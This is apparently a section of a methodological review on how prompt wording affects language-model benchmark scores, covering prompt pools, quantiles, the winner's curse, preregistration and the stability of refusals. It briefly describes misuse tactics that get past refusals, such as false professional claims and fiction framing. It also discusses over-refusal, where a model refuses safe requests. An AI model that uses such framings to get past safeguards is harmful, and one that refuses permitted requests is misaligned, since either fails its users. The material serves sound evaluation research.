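The definition also does little to guarantee an accurate estimate of the distribution's width. The largest variance for any model in the study was 0.0051, so an evaluator who ran one prompt and reported a variance of zero would still be within the margin of 0.01. The definition guarantees nothing about the tails, and with 35 prompts the 5% quantile is the second-lowest score.

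A larger sample only brings the estimate closer to the pool's average. Lior and colleagues treat all meaning-preserving versions of a prompt as equally likely, which is a convenient assumption rather than a finding about users. With enough samples from the pool of near copies, their method would give a mean of about 68%, although the independently written templates averaged 55%.

### Three populations of prompt writers

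A prompt pool can represent the different groups of people who will use the model. Ordinary users mostly ask plain questions, sometimes with personal details. Skilled users write structured instructions. People trying to misuse the model use whatever gets past a refusal. In the invented example below, one model receives the same harmful requests in five styles, and the last three columns show how often each group uses each style.

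| Style of prompt | Harmful-response rate | Ordinary users | Skilled users | People seeking misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 2% | 70% | 20% | 5% |
| Question with personal details | 4% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Structured instructions | 6% | 4% | 60% | 10% |
| False claim of a professional purpose | 15% | 1% | 8% | 40% |
| Request disguised as fiction | 30% | 0% | 2% | 40% |

With these shares as weights, the median harmful-response rate is 2% for ordinary users, 6% for skilled users and 15% for people trying to misuse the model. The 95% quantiles are 4%, 15% and 30%. The model and its five rates are the same for all three groups.

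In the same example, the 95% quantile for ordinary users is 4%, which is lower than the median for skilled users. So the 95% quantile can't always be read as an expert's result, which is how Maia Polo and colleagues interpret it.

Paraphrase tools and format grammars can't build the misuse pool, because its prompts change the meaning of the original request. A false claim to be a doctor adds information, so a prompt containing one falls outside the set that ReliableEval samples from. AILuminate covers part of this pool. Half of its prompts imitate malicious or vulnerable users who ask directly, and half imitate users who know a little about safety measures and add a misleading context. Ghosh and colleagues state that neither group represents an expert attacker who adjusts each attempt to the model's last reply. A fixed pool can't fully represent such an attacker, because its prompts are written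 before the model replies.

### Who chooses the pool

Developers often choose the prompts for their own results. MTEB, a benchmark suite for embedding models, lets whoever submits a model set its prompt. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen compared the published scores of six such models with the scores from their own set of about 40 prompts per task. For most of the models, the published score was above the median. When one model, bge-large, used its best prompts and its rivals kept their default ones, it rose from fifth place to third. When bge-small used its best prompts and its rivals used their worst, it rose from last place to first. Contributors don't control their rivals' prompts, so this last result is a bound on manipulation rather than a likely outcome. A developer may also choose a flattering prompt unintentionally, by reporting the one that worked best during development.

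*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) warns that researchers could try many prompts and report only the favorable results. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) adds that they may do so subconsciously. To address this, the 2023 paper proposes publishing the code and showing results under many variations of the prompt.

Reporting scores across many prompts helps less when the person reporting them also selects the prompts. Suppose a developer writes 200 templates, tests them all and drops the lower-scoring half. The median of the remaining 100 is roughly the 75% quantile of the original pool. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, this raises the reported median by about 2.7 points, and the report still covers 100 templates. A developer who wants scores to look consistent can vary only the punctuation. Even an honest exclusion can matter a great deal,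 as with the one broken template that Messing left out of the MMLU analysis.

Fixing the pool in advance prevents this kind of selection. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a strict version for researchers who use language models to label data. The researcher publicly commits to the prompts, settings, exclusion rules and analysis, then runs them on the first eligible model released afterwards. In two tasks with no real effect, configurations that produced a false effect on one model failed to reproduce it on the next in about 73% of cases. In a preregistered trial, six of seven configurations failed to reproduce the false effect.

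Much of that 73% may be due to luck that didn't repeat. In one task, a model had to say on which of two days a person ate fewer calories, and a configuration counted as producing a false effect if the model chose the second day in at least 53% of 100 pairs. A model that guessed at random would reach that threshold about 31% of the time, so a configuration that reached it by luck would fail on the next model about 69% of the time. The protocol therefore protects well against lucky picks, but it wouldn't rule out a prompt that makes many models look better than they are.

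An outside evaluator could use the protocol almost unchanged by committing to a pool of prompt templates before the tested model exists. The protocol protects less well against a developer, who controls both the model and the prompts and could train on the templates after committing to them.

Publishing how the prompt pool was built lets others check it for near copies and missing styles. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) published all of its original and paraphrased prompts, the paraphrasing instruction, and the name and settings of the model that wrote the paraphrases. A developer should also list the templates it discarded and why, since readers can't detect selection from the templates that were kept.

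Publishing every prompt would let developers tune a model to the test, so AILuminate publishes only some of them. It has two sets of 12,000 prompts, a practice set and an official set, drawn at random from the same collection. Developers can request the practice set, a tenth of which is public. MLCommons keeps the official set confidential and has reserve prompts to rotate into it. The two sets should be similarly difficult, so a model that does much better on the practice set has probably been tuned to it. MLCommons also bought the prompts in roughly equal numbers from three outside suppliers, so that no single author's habits dominate. These prompts are whole requests, or items, but the same design would work for templates.

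An evaluator can publish the template generator and draw the sample at random only after the developer has finished the model. Outsiders could then check how the pool was made, and the developer could not know in advance which templates would be used. The developer could still train on thousands of the generator's outputs, so some templates should come from a source the developer has never seen.

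## Which number to report

Even with a fixed pool, an evaluator can report very different numbers for one model. In the invented example with three templates, these numbers range from 50% to 100%, and all are correct. They correspond to different ways of using the model, so the number to publish depends on what the reader has to decide.

| Statistic | Value in the example | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
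| One specified prompt | 50% or 75% | Launching a product that always uses that prompt |
| Mean | 58% | Comparing models for many users or many tasks |
| Median | 50% | Judging what a typical prompt achieves |
| 5% quantile | 50% | Releasing a model to people who may prompt it badly |
| 95% quantile | 75% | Judging what a skilled prompt writer achieves |
| Maximum | 75% | Picking a prompt to deploy, before a retest |
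| Spread | 25 points | Deciding whether prompt effects need a closer look |
| Best template for each item | 100% | Judging what a persistent user who can check answers achieves |

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) argued in *State of What Art?* that evaluators should choose a statistic based on how the score will be used. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, 25 of which had around 200 paraphrased instructions each. On most tasks, the top three models under the benchmark's original instruction were not the top three by average or best score across the paraphrases. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so current ones may differ less.

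### The case for one specified prompt

Many evaluators still prefer to fix one prompt, for good reasons. Tests are often meant to show change, and if last year's model scored 61% and this year's scores 68% under the same template, an easier template can't explain the gain. Anyone who has the template, the items and the model can repeat the measurement. A template that the benchmark's author fixed years ago also leaves a developer nothing to choose, whereas a pool of 100 templates gives the developer many choices that could be made to favor its model. A run with one prompt needs only one answer per item, which matters when each item takes an AI agent hours. And a company whose product puts every request into the same template has little use for scores under templates it will never use; even Sclar and colleagues accept a single format in that case.

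The argument from comparability is only partly right. Write the score of model $m$ under template $i$ as

$$S_{mi} = \mu_m + a_i + d_{mi},$$

where $\mu_m$ is the model's average over templates, $a_i$ is the template's effect on all models alike, and $d_{mi}$ is how well the template happens to suit this model. Under a shared template, the difference between two models is

$$S_{1i} - S_{2i} = (\mu_1 - \mu_2) + (d_{1i} - d_{2i}).$$

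Comparing two models on the same template cancels the common effect $a_i$, but not $d$, the fit between template and model. If $d$ has a standard deviation of 2 points, a single template measures the difference between the models with an error of about 2.8 points. A gain of 7 points would be too large to put down to that error, but a gain of 3 might be due to it alone. A fixed pool of ten templates cuts the error to 0.9 points, and its scores are just as comparable over time because the pool doesn't change either.

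Results from older models suggest that how well a prompt suits a particular model can matter a great deal. In 15 of 25 tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues found two valid paraphrases under which the models ranked in mostly opposite orders. They searched for the pair that disagreed most and scored each template on no more than 100 items, so chance probably contributed to the disagreement.

An evaluator can publish a pool of prompts as easily as a single prompt, and others can rerun it exactly. A score from a single prompt is also repeatable, but a colleague who writes a different prompt for the same test may reach a different conclusion. And nobody else can repeat the score exactly if the developer keeps the prompt private, as Mizrahi and colleagues say the developers of LLaMA, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini did in their original reports. Committing to the pool in advance addresses the concern that an evaluator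 could pick prompts to tilt the result.

Estimating the mean across prompts need not cost more than a single-prompt run, because the evaluator can give each item a randomly chosen template and collect one answer per item. Mizrahi and colleagues did this 20 times for four OpenAI models, where running every paraphrase would have been too expensive. Even one pass averages over many templates instead of relying on one. Quantiles require more answers, about as many as two to four single-prompt runs per MMLU subject with PromptEval. That may be impractical for a test made of day-long agent tasks, in which case random assignment is the sensible compromise.

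When a model will be deployed with a known prompt, the score under that prompt should come first. This doesn't help with general-purpose chatbots, because their users write their own prompts. It also doesn't make comparisons between models fair. A company that has spent weeks on the prompt for its own model may beat a rival model that it ran with the first prompt it tried, which is why Sclar and colleagues encourage researchers to compute the range of scores for a comparison model whose prompt they haven't tuned.

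An evaluator can combine the two kinds of report by including the single prompt in the pool and stating where its score falls, as in "68% under the benchmark's own prompt, which is the 80% quantile". This position matters because original prompts often give higher scores than their paraphrases do. For the four OpenAI models, the original instruction beat the estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5% of cases, and for the oldest of them, davinci, it added 21 points on average.

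### The middle and the tails

The mean is the score to expect from a prompt drawn at random from the pool. Mizrahi and colleagues think developers should routinely report it for new models. The median differs most from the mean when a few templates fail badly. If 95 templates score 70% and five score zero, the mean is 66.5% and the median is 70%. The median is the better summary if those five scored zero because the scorer couldn't parse the answers. But if real users write prompts like those five, the median leaves out failures they would encounter.

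The mean is also easier to combine across tasks. Suppose one template scores 50% in law and 70% in chemistry, and another scores 70% in law and 50% in chemistry. Both score 60% overall, but averaging the two subjects' 5% quantiles would give 50%. Quantiles for a whole benchmark therefore have to be computed from each template's score on the whole benchmark, while the mean can also be computed from the subject means.

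The lower tail matters to a company that can't choose its users' prompts. A 5% quantile of 60% means that at least 95% of the templates in the pool score 60% or more, and a buyer can put that in a contract. For socially sensitive tasks such as classifying stereotypes, Sclar and colleagues similarly want developers to report the range of scores that a non-adversarial user might encounter. For a harmful-response rate, the upper tail matters instead, because higher is worse.

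The highest scores matter to a developer who will find a good template and use only that one. Mizrahi and colleagues report the maximum, which they call MaxP, for this case. On a task of finding rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the best maximum, at 74%, but averaged 17% and 15%. Either model might be a reasonable choice for a company with one fixed task, but a company running a public chatbot should avoid both. Luck alone can't produce a gap of nearly 60 points between maximum and average, though the scoring script may have rejected some right answers because of their form.

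Sometimes the choice of statistic doesn't affect which model ranks higher. If one model scores at least as high as another at every quantile, it also has at least as high a mean, median and maximum. Statisticians call this stochastic dominance, and Maia Polo and colleagues suggest using it to compare models when risk matters. An evaluator can check for it by plotting the two quantile curves, and has to say whose prompts matter only if the curves cross.

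### Combined scores and measures of sensitivity

Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a single number for products that need both a high peak and steady results, such as a chatbot with many functions. They first define saturation, which is 1 when the best template is no better than the average one, and then multiply:

$$\text{Sat} = 1 - (\text{MaxP} - \text{AvgP}), \qquad \text{CPS} = \text{Sat} \times \text{MaxP}.$$

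AvgP is the mean, and CPS is the combined performance score. The three-template example has a saturation of 0.83 and a CPS of 62.5%. Falcon-Instruct-7B has a CPS of about 32% on the rhyming task, far below its maximum score of 74%.

CPS can rank a model lower for having a higher maximum, even when the average is the same. If two models both average 50% but their best templates score 75% and 90%, their combined scores are 56% and 54% respectively. Once the maximum is more than halfway from the average to 100%, raising it further lowers the score. A penalty for inconsistency is defensible, but the formula doesn't tie its size to how much inconsistency harms a user. Publishing the mean and the upper tail separately is more informative and takes no more work. Even so, *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, uses CPS alongside the average. It also rates each prompt by its average score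 across models.

Spread, the gap between a model's highest and lowest scores across templates, can't rank models because it doesn't reflect how high the scores are; a model that scores 20% under every template has a spread of zero. A large spread is a reason to investigate further. Adding templates can increase the spread but never reduce it, so the distance between the 5% and 95% quantiles is a better measure of variation for comparing studies.

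Any measure built on scores also ignores what happens among the wrong answers. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, point out that a model that always gives the same wrong answer looks just like one that gives a new wrong answer for each prompt. Their index takes $N$ equivalent prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and the model's responses $y_1, \dots, y_N$, and measures how much each response's probability changes when another prompt replaces its own:

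$$\psi = \underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}}\; \frac{\left|\log P(y_j \mid x_i) - \log P(y_j \mid x_j)\right|}{L_j}.$$

The mean runs over every ordered pair of different prompts. Dividing by $L_j$, the length of response $j$, keeps long responses from dominating. The index is zero if each response has the same probability under every prompt.

In eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, changing the template had the largest effect on multiple-choice tests, while paraphrasing usually had the largest effect on open-ended ones. For the chat version of Llama-3-8B, the index on MMLU was 1.05 for templates and 0.13 for paraphrases. On a set of open-ended instructions, it was 0.15 for templates and 0.41 for paraphrases. A pool of prompts that varies only the layout would therefore miss most of the sensitivity in open-ended tests of such models. The index requires access to the model's probabilities,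 which commercial providers often withhold, and a model that is consistently wrong can still score a perfect zero, so the index is more useful to developers than to people deciding whether to use a model.

### People who try more than once

A quantile describes somebody who uses one template, but many people try several. Suppose a user draws $k$ templates at random from a large pool, tests them all, and keeps the best. Each draw has a 95% chance of scoring at or below the 95% quantile, so the chance that all $k$ do is $0.95^k$. The chance that at least one scores higher is

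$$P(\text{best of } k > Q(95\%)) = 1 - 0.95^k.$$

A person with no skill at writing prompts who tries $k = 14$ of them has about a 51% chance of beating the score that Maia Polo and colleagues associate with an expert.

The same reasoning gives which quantile to report for a given amount of effort. The best of $k$ templates has an even chance of exceeding the $p$ quantile when $p^k = 0.5$, so $p = 0.5^{1/k}$.

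| Templates tried | Chance of beating the 95% quantile | Quantile that the best one beats half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 5 | 23% | 87% |
| 14 | 51% | 95% |
| 45 | 90% | 98% |

The formula assumes that few templates tie at the quantile. In the three-template example, the 95% quantile is the maximum, so no number of tries can beat it. The formula also assumes that the user can tell which template is best and draws templates at random. A user who learns from each failure should do better.

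A user who retries each item with different templates can succeed much more often than one who keeps the same template for all items, as we have assumed so far. In the three-template example, templates 1 and 2 together solve all four items, so a user who tries every template on each item and recognises a right answer has a success rate of 100%. Trying two of the three templates, chosen at random for each item, would succeed 92% of the time on average.

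For a large pool, let $\bar{Y}_j$ again be the share of templates under which the model gets item $j$ right. With $k$ random templates per item, the expected success rate is

$$R_k = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left[1 - (1-\bar{Y}_j)^k\right].$$

Two models with the same performance distribution can have very different values of $R_k$. Suppose both models score 50% under every template. The first gets each item right under half of the templates, while the second gets half the items right under every template and the other half under none. After ten tries per item, the first succeeds on 99.9% of items and the second on 50%. Template scores can't distinguish the two, so an evaluator who cares about persistent users has to keep and analyse each item's results.

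Whether $R_k$ is a fair number to report depends on whether the user can check the answers. A programmer can run a piece of code to see if it works, but a student given three different answers to a multiple-choice question can't tell which is right, so the mean is more accurate in the student's case. Pass@k, a common measure, counts an item as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeds. NAAIMES notes more generally that choosing pass@k over the mean of the attempts or the majority answer changes what the test measures, and therefore asks evaluators to document the choice.

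### Why the best observed score is too high

The maximum has another problem, which affects anyone who publishes the score of a winning prompt. Suppose 100 templates are equally good, each with a true score of 45%, and an evaluator tests each one on its own 200 items. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{200}} \approx 3.5 \text{ points}.$$

The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The top template will therefore score about $45 + 2.5 \times 3.5 \approx 54\%$, although it is no better than the others. The lowest will score about 36%, so the evaluator will report an 18-point spread even though the templates do not differ. The observed 95% quantile is also too high, at about 51%, but the median stays close to 45%.

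Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that when researchers choose among prompts, the model doesn't change, and the bias comes from using the same data to pick the prompt and to report its score.

The overstatement shrinks only with the square root of the number of items, so getting it below 1 point in this example would take about 15,600 items per template. Running every template on the same items reduces the overstatement without adding items, because an easy draw then raises all the templates' scores together. If this shared luck gives the scores of any two templates a correlation of $\rho$, the overstatement is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.75, it would be 4.4 points instead of 8.8.

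Another approach is to pool the evidence. All 20,000 answers together put the average at 45% with a standard error of about 0.35 points. The evaluator can then pull each template's score $S_i$ towards the average $\bar{S}$:

$$\hat{S}_i = \bar{S} + w\,(S_i - \bar{S}), \qquad w = \frac{\text{variance of true scores}}{\text{variance of true scores} + \text{noise variance}}.$$

In the example, the scores vary no more than noise alone would cause, so $w$ is close to zero and every estimate is near 45%. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the same as the noise, $w$ would be one half, and a template observed at 54% would be estimated at 49.5%. PromptEval also pools evidence, but its estimates are least accurate in the tails.

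Pooling works better on average than for any one winner. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested this kind of shrinkage on programs that repeatedly propose new candidates and keep the ones that score well. Shrinkage removed most of the average bias, but when the program chose between candidates on 16 items and accepted them greedily, the estimated gains in individual settings were still off by between −8.5 and +5.8 points.

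To support a claim about a single prompt, the evaluator should retest the highest-scoring prompt on fresh items, as Mizrahi and colleagues advise. In the example, the retest would give 45% on average, with a standard error of 3.5 points for 200 items. The retest corrects the chosen prompt's score, but it can't show that the evaluator chose the best prompt.

To keep fresh items for the final score, NAAIMES suggests, as a starting point, using two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% of the items for tuning prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final score. It describes tuning on the reported items as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. A benchmark with 200 items would leave about 50 for the final score, which gives a standard error of 7 points at a true score of 45%. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of items matters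 more. On a small test, an evaluator who wants to search for a good prompt may need to write more questions.

If there are no spare items, a statistical correction is possible. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) presents one for leaderboards, which compare models instead of templates. The program randomly draws $m$ items from the benchmark's $N$, with repeats allowed and $m$ smaller than $N$, and finds the model with the highest score on that sample. It then subtracts that model's score on the full benchmark from its score on the sample. The program averages this difference over thousands of samples, multiplies the average by $\sqrt{m/N}$, and subtracts the result from the published top score.

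On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, the correction lowers the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score there rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. When Xu and colleagues picked winners on half of the items and checked them on the other half, the correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The calculation doesn't require the competitors to be models, so it could also be applied to templates. It needs results for every template on every item, so it can't use the mostly empty tables that PromptEval works from.

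Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, argue that the winning prompt's score is often the wrong quantity to estimate. A company that regularly tunes its prompts wants to know what score to expect on new data if it runs the search and deploys whatever prompt the search returns. Their method, SIREN, takes a shortlist of prompts from a finished search and repeatedly splits a separate set of items in two. In each split, it uses one part to set a weight for each prompt and the other to calculate the weighted average of the prompts' scores.

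In SIREN's main experiments, each prompt's weight is proportional to $e^{s}$, where $s$ is its score between 0 and 1, so the weights are nearly equal. Prompts that score 75%, 50% and 50% get weights of about 39%, 30% and 30%. If they score the same on the held-out items, the estimate is 60%, close to their plain mean of 58% and far from the winner's 75%. With that setting, SIREN mostly measures the average performance of the shortlisted prompts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its target can differ from the performance of the prompt a search would return. A company that will deploy only the winner should use weights that favor the top scorer more strongly, or a plain retest.

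### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance recognises prompt variation as a source of uncertainty but leaves most of the choices above to the evaluator. In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary practices, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft discusses sensitivity analyses and warns that a statistical analysis may leave out factors such as prompt format. It also notes that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior", and classes measuring worst cases as an emerging practice.

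The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further. They ask evaluators to report how results change under rephrased prompts, run each task several times, and publish worst-case results alongside the average. Their evidence comes from more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 frontier models. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while a combined measure of consistency, robustness and predictability barely improved. AI agents often coped well with technical faults, such as a service that failed to respond, but failed when someone reworded the same request. This finding is useful to compare with the small paraphrase effects in Brittlebench, which come from multiple-choice questions.

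NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* asks evaluators to say whether they are estimating benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, or generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST draws this distinction for questions, but it also applies to prompt templates. If an evaluator runs ten templates in full and makes a claim about only those ten, the choice of templates adds no sampling error to the mean score. If the claim is about all prompts of that kind, and the ten scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the choice of templates adds a standard error of about 0.9 points.

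NAAIMES gives the most practical instructions. It calls for standard errors or intervals with every result and a record of every setting tried and discarded. It also recommends running tests in established software, such as Inspect from the UK's AI Security Institute or Moonshot from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, and saving the prompt templates with the logs. These tools make it easier for others to rerun an evaluation, but they don't ensure that it uses more than one template. NAAIMES doesn't specify a quantile or a minimum number of templates. Its advice to use worst-case statistics for risk is also limited in scope, because the document mainly covers capability tests and leaves out refusal tests and other measures of what a model tends to do.

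Under this guidance, a reasonable report on a general-purpose model would give the mean score with an interval, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles across prompts, and the score of the benchmark's own prompt and where it falls among the others. If the report names a best prompt, that prompt's score should come from items that weren't used to choose it. Results for individual items should be available so that readers can work out success rates after several tries. Anyone setting a capability threshold also needs to specify which of these numbers counts.

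The evaluator should choose the headline number before seeing any results. A developer who chooses between the mean, the median and the maximum afterwards has much the same freedom as one who picks among prompts. NAAIMES already treats preregistration as best practice, with evaluators agreeing on the experiments and on draft reports before they get access to the model. Adding the prompt pool and the headline statistic to that plan would take almost no extra work.

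## Prompt variation in tests of refusal and alignment

A mathematics question has the same correct answer however an evaluator phrases it, so if accuracy falls after a rewording, either the model or the scorer did worse. Most tests of what a model tends to do have no such fixed answer, so differences in results between wordings are part of the model's behaviour, not measurement error.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that averaging over varied prompts can give a decent estimate of a capability, but they doubt that it works for questionnaires about a model's values or hypothetical conduct, because the differences between behaviours are often categorical. A model that says it would report a fraud under half of the wordings and hide it under the other half has no meaningful average answer. If the evaluator treats the answers as forecasts of what the model would do, some of them must be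 false. The effect of wording can also be larger than the effect being measured. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) cites work by Khan and colleagues in which trivial format changes shifted models' answers by more than the cross-cultural differences under study.

An average makes more sense for a harmful-response rate. The judge labels each response as harmful or not, so if the judge's prompt is sound, the mean over a prompt pool is the chance that a request drawn from that pool gets a harmful response.

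### When a rewording changes the request

A model can get a perfect harmful-response rate by refusing everything, so evaluators also test for over-refusal. One such test, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 unsafe prompts built on the same surface templates. *PsychoSafe* (2026) used it to test a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that asks for psychologically informed refusals. With this system prompt, refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 59.0% to 78.5%, and refusals of safe prompts rose from 13.2% to 24.0%.

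Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgments, can separate two possible causes. Let $H$ be the share of unsafe prompts that the model refuses, $F$ the share of safe prompts that it refuses, and $z$ the function that converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

$d'$ measures how well the model tells unsafe requests from safe ones, and $c$ falls as the model becomes readier to refuse anything. In the *PsychoSafe* test, $d'$ rose only from 1.34 to 1.50, while $c$ fell from 0.44 to −0.04. The system prompt mainly made the model more cautious, but an evaluator who tested only unsafe requests would have recorded a 20-point gain in safety. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about system prompts in general. These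 prompts ask for different behaviour, so their effect isn't strictly prompt sensitivity. But a safety test's template may include such an instruction, and changing it could shift the refusal rate in the same way.

Small edits can also change what a request seems to be for. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes a test of whether a model encourages drunk driving. In an early version, users asked for permission to drive after drinking, so a model could score highly just by reassuring users about everything. In 48 of the new version's 80 prompts, users ask about topics such as commutes or nights out without raising drinking and driving, so the model shows the behaviour only if it encourages drunk driving without being asked about it. Both versions nominally test the same tendency, but the first mostly measured agreeableness. The right response may also depend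 on who is asking, since *Safe for Whom?* found that a judge rated the same advice as less safe when it had information showing that the user was highly vulnerable.

A pool of prompt variants for a refusal test needs a stricter check than one for an accuracy test. Both the facts requested and the apparent purpose must stay the same across variants. Variants that change the purpose are still worth testing, but their results belong in a separate distribution.

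### Rewording compared with plain repetition

In mid-2026, participants in ARENA, an AI safety training programme, spent five days testing whether rewording prompts changes the results of alignment tests. They ran 14 models on tests of honesty, attempts to persuade, and sycophancy. GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of each base prompt, ranging from typos and formatting changes to shifts in tone and sentiment. The team ran each base prompt 20 times and each variation four times, and LLM judges scored the responses.

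More capable models were not less affected, and deeper changes did not have larger effects, although the participants had expected both. A variation that raised the measured misalignment of one model often lowered it in another, or had no effect on a different test. The exception was hypothetical framing, which consistently raised sycophancy scores. The effect was larger in less capable models, though a few weak Llama models account for much of that trend. Framing a question as hypothetical arguably changes what the user is asking, so the models may have been responding to a different request.

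The project's main weakness is that it used only seven base prompts, two each for honesty and persuasion and three for sycophancy, so its results may not apply to other situations. The test was also too small to detect moderate effects in a single model. For a behavior with two base prompts, each variation has eight responses and the baseline has 40. If the model is dishonest half the time, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 19 points, so a real change of 20 points could easily go unnoticed. Finding no pattern is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

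The most useful part of the design is its control, in which the participants compared the changes caused by rewording a prompt with the changes from running the same prompt again. On the sycophancy test, rewording changed almost all models' scores more than repetition did. Most models showed the same pattern on the other two tests, but less clearly.

The control matters because much of the disagreement between two wordings would occur without any rewording. Suppose a model gives a harmful response with probability $p_1$ under one wording and $p_2$ under another. If the evaluator runs each wording once, the two results differ with probability $p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)$. If the evaluator instead runs the same wording twice, they differ with probability $2p_1(1-p_1)$ or $2p_2(1-p_2)$. Subtracting the average of these last two from the first leaves

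$$\text{excess disagreement} = (p_1 - p_2)^2.$$

If a model refuses a request 10% of the time under one wording and 30% under another, two runs with different wordings will disagree 34% of the time. Two runs with the same wording will disagree 30% of the time, averaged over the two wordings. The excess of 4 percentage points is the square of the difference in refusal rates (0.2² = 0.04). Running each wording twice is enough to estimate this excess if the test has many requests.

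### Refusals that flip without any rewording

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often refusals change when the prompt stays the same. Larsen gave four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model received each request at four temperatures with five random seeds, producing 20 responses per request from each model and 70,080 in total. An LLM judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests whose label changed at least once.

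| Model | Five seeds, temperature 0 | Five seeds, temperature 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

These figures, like the spread across templates, can only grow as the evaluator adds runs. They also depend on how responses are labeled. Averaged over the models, 24.9% of requests changed label, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal. In a closer look at Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the copyright requests and none of the self-harm requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared a label. Zhang's judge prompts also produced the most disagreement on copyright, so part of the instability probably reflects an unclear rule about what counts as harm.

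The judge also caused some flips. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, but for nine of those requests the judge did not give all five the same label. For Llama, this happened with one of 643 such requests.

Larsen also asked how well a single response represents a model. For Llama 3.1 8B, one response matched the majority label of all 20 runs 92.5% of the time, and ten responses matched it 97.8% of the time. But the majority label is a poor standard for safety. If a model refuses a request 11 times and complies nine times, the majority label is "refuse", so a test can match the label perfectly and still miss a 45% compliance rate.

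A single run is much better for estimating the overall rate than for finding out which requests are risky, so repeats are most valuable for the second purpose. Even if the outcome were a coin flip for a quarter of the 876 requests, randomness in the responses would give the overall rate a standard error of only about 0.8 percentage points with one response per request, because the random differences mostly cancel out.

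*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts a method engineers use to make electronics fail quickly. Broadwater tested four models on 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. The first round had three runs per prompt at temperature 0, as in an ordinary benchmark. The second had 100 runs at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. In the first round, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 and Gemma 3N scored 0.978 on a scale where 1 is fully safe. In the second, their failure rates at temperature 0 were 7.8% and 19.5%.

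The comparison doesn't support Broadwater's conclusion that shallow testing hides large differences between models, because three runs and 100 runs at the same temperature have the same expected average. The scale gives half a point to a response that fails to refuse clearly, but applying it to the second round's 9,000 responses gives Gemma about 0.88, still far below the first round's 0.978. The first round had 270 responses, too many for chance to explain the difference. Something else probably differed between the rounds, perhaps the grading.

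Broadwater's breakdown of the failures is more informative, since a failure rate is hard to use without a definition of failure. Gemma failed 4.25 times as often as GPT-OSS when only harmful responses counted as failures. Adding responses that did not explicitly refuse raised the ratio to 11.4, and adding incoherent ones lowered it to 2.5, because most of GPT-OSS's failures were incoherent.

### How a median can hide a thousand failures

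Broadwater multiplies the failure rate by the number of requests to get the expected number of failures. If a model gives a harmful response to 0.1% of requests of some kind, and users send a million of them, the expected number is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1{,}000.$$

Now suppose that the requests arrive in equal numbers through 100 templates. The model never fails under 99 of them and fails 10% of the time under the last. The average failure rate is 0.1%, so the model still produces 1,000 harmful responses, all from the 10,000 requests that use the last template. The median, 95% quantile and 99% quantile across templates are all zero, so only the mean and the maximum show the problem.

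An ordinary test might not reveal a rare failure. If a model fails on 0.1% of requests, a test of 400 independent requests will record no failures 67% of the time. An evaluator needs about 3,000 responses without a failure to rule out a 0.1% failure rate with 95% confidence. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

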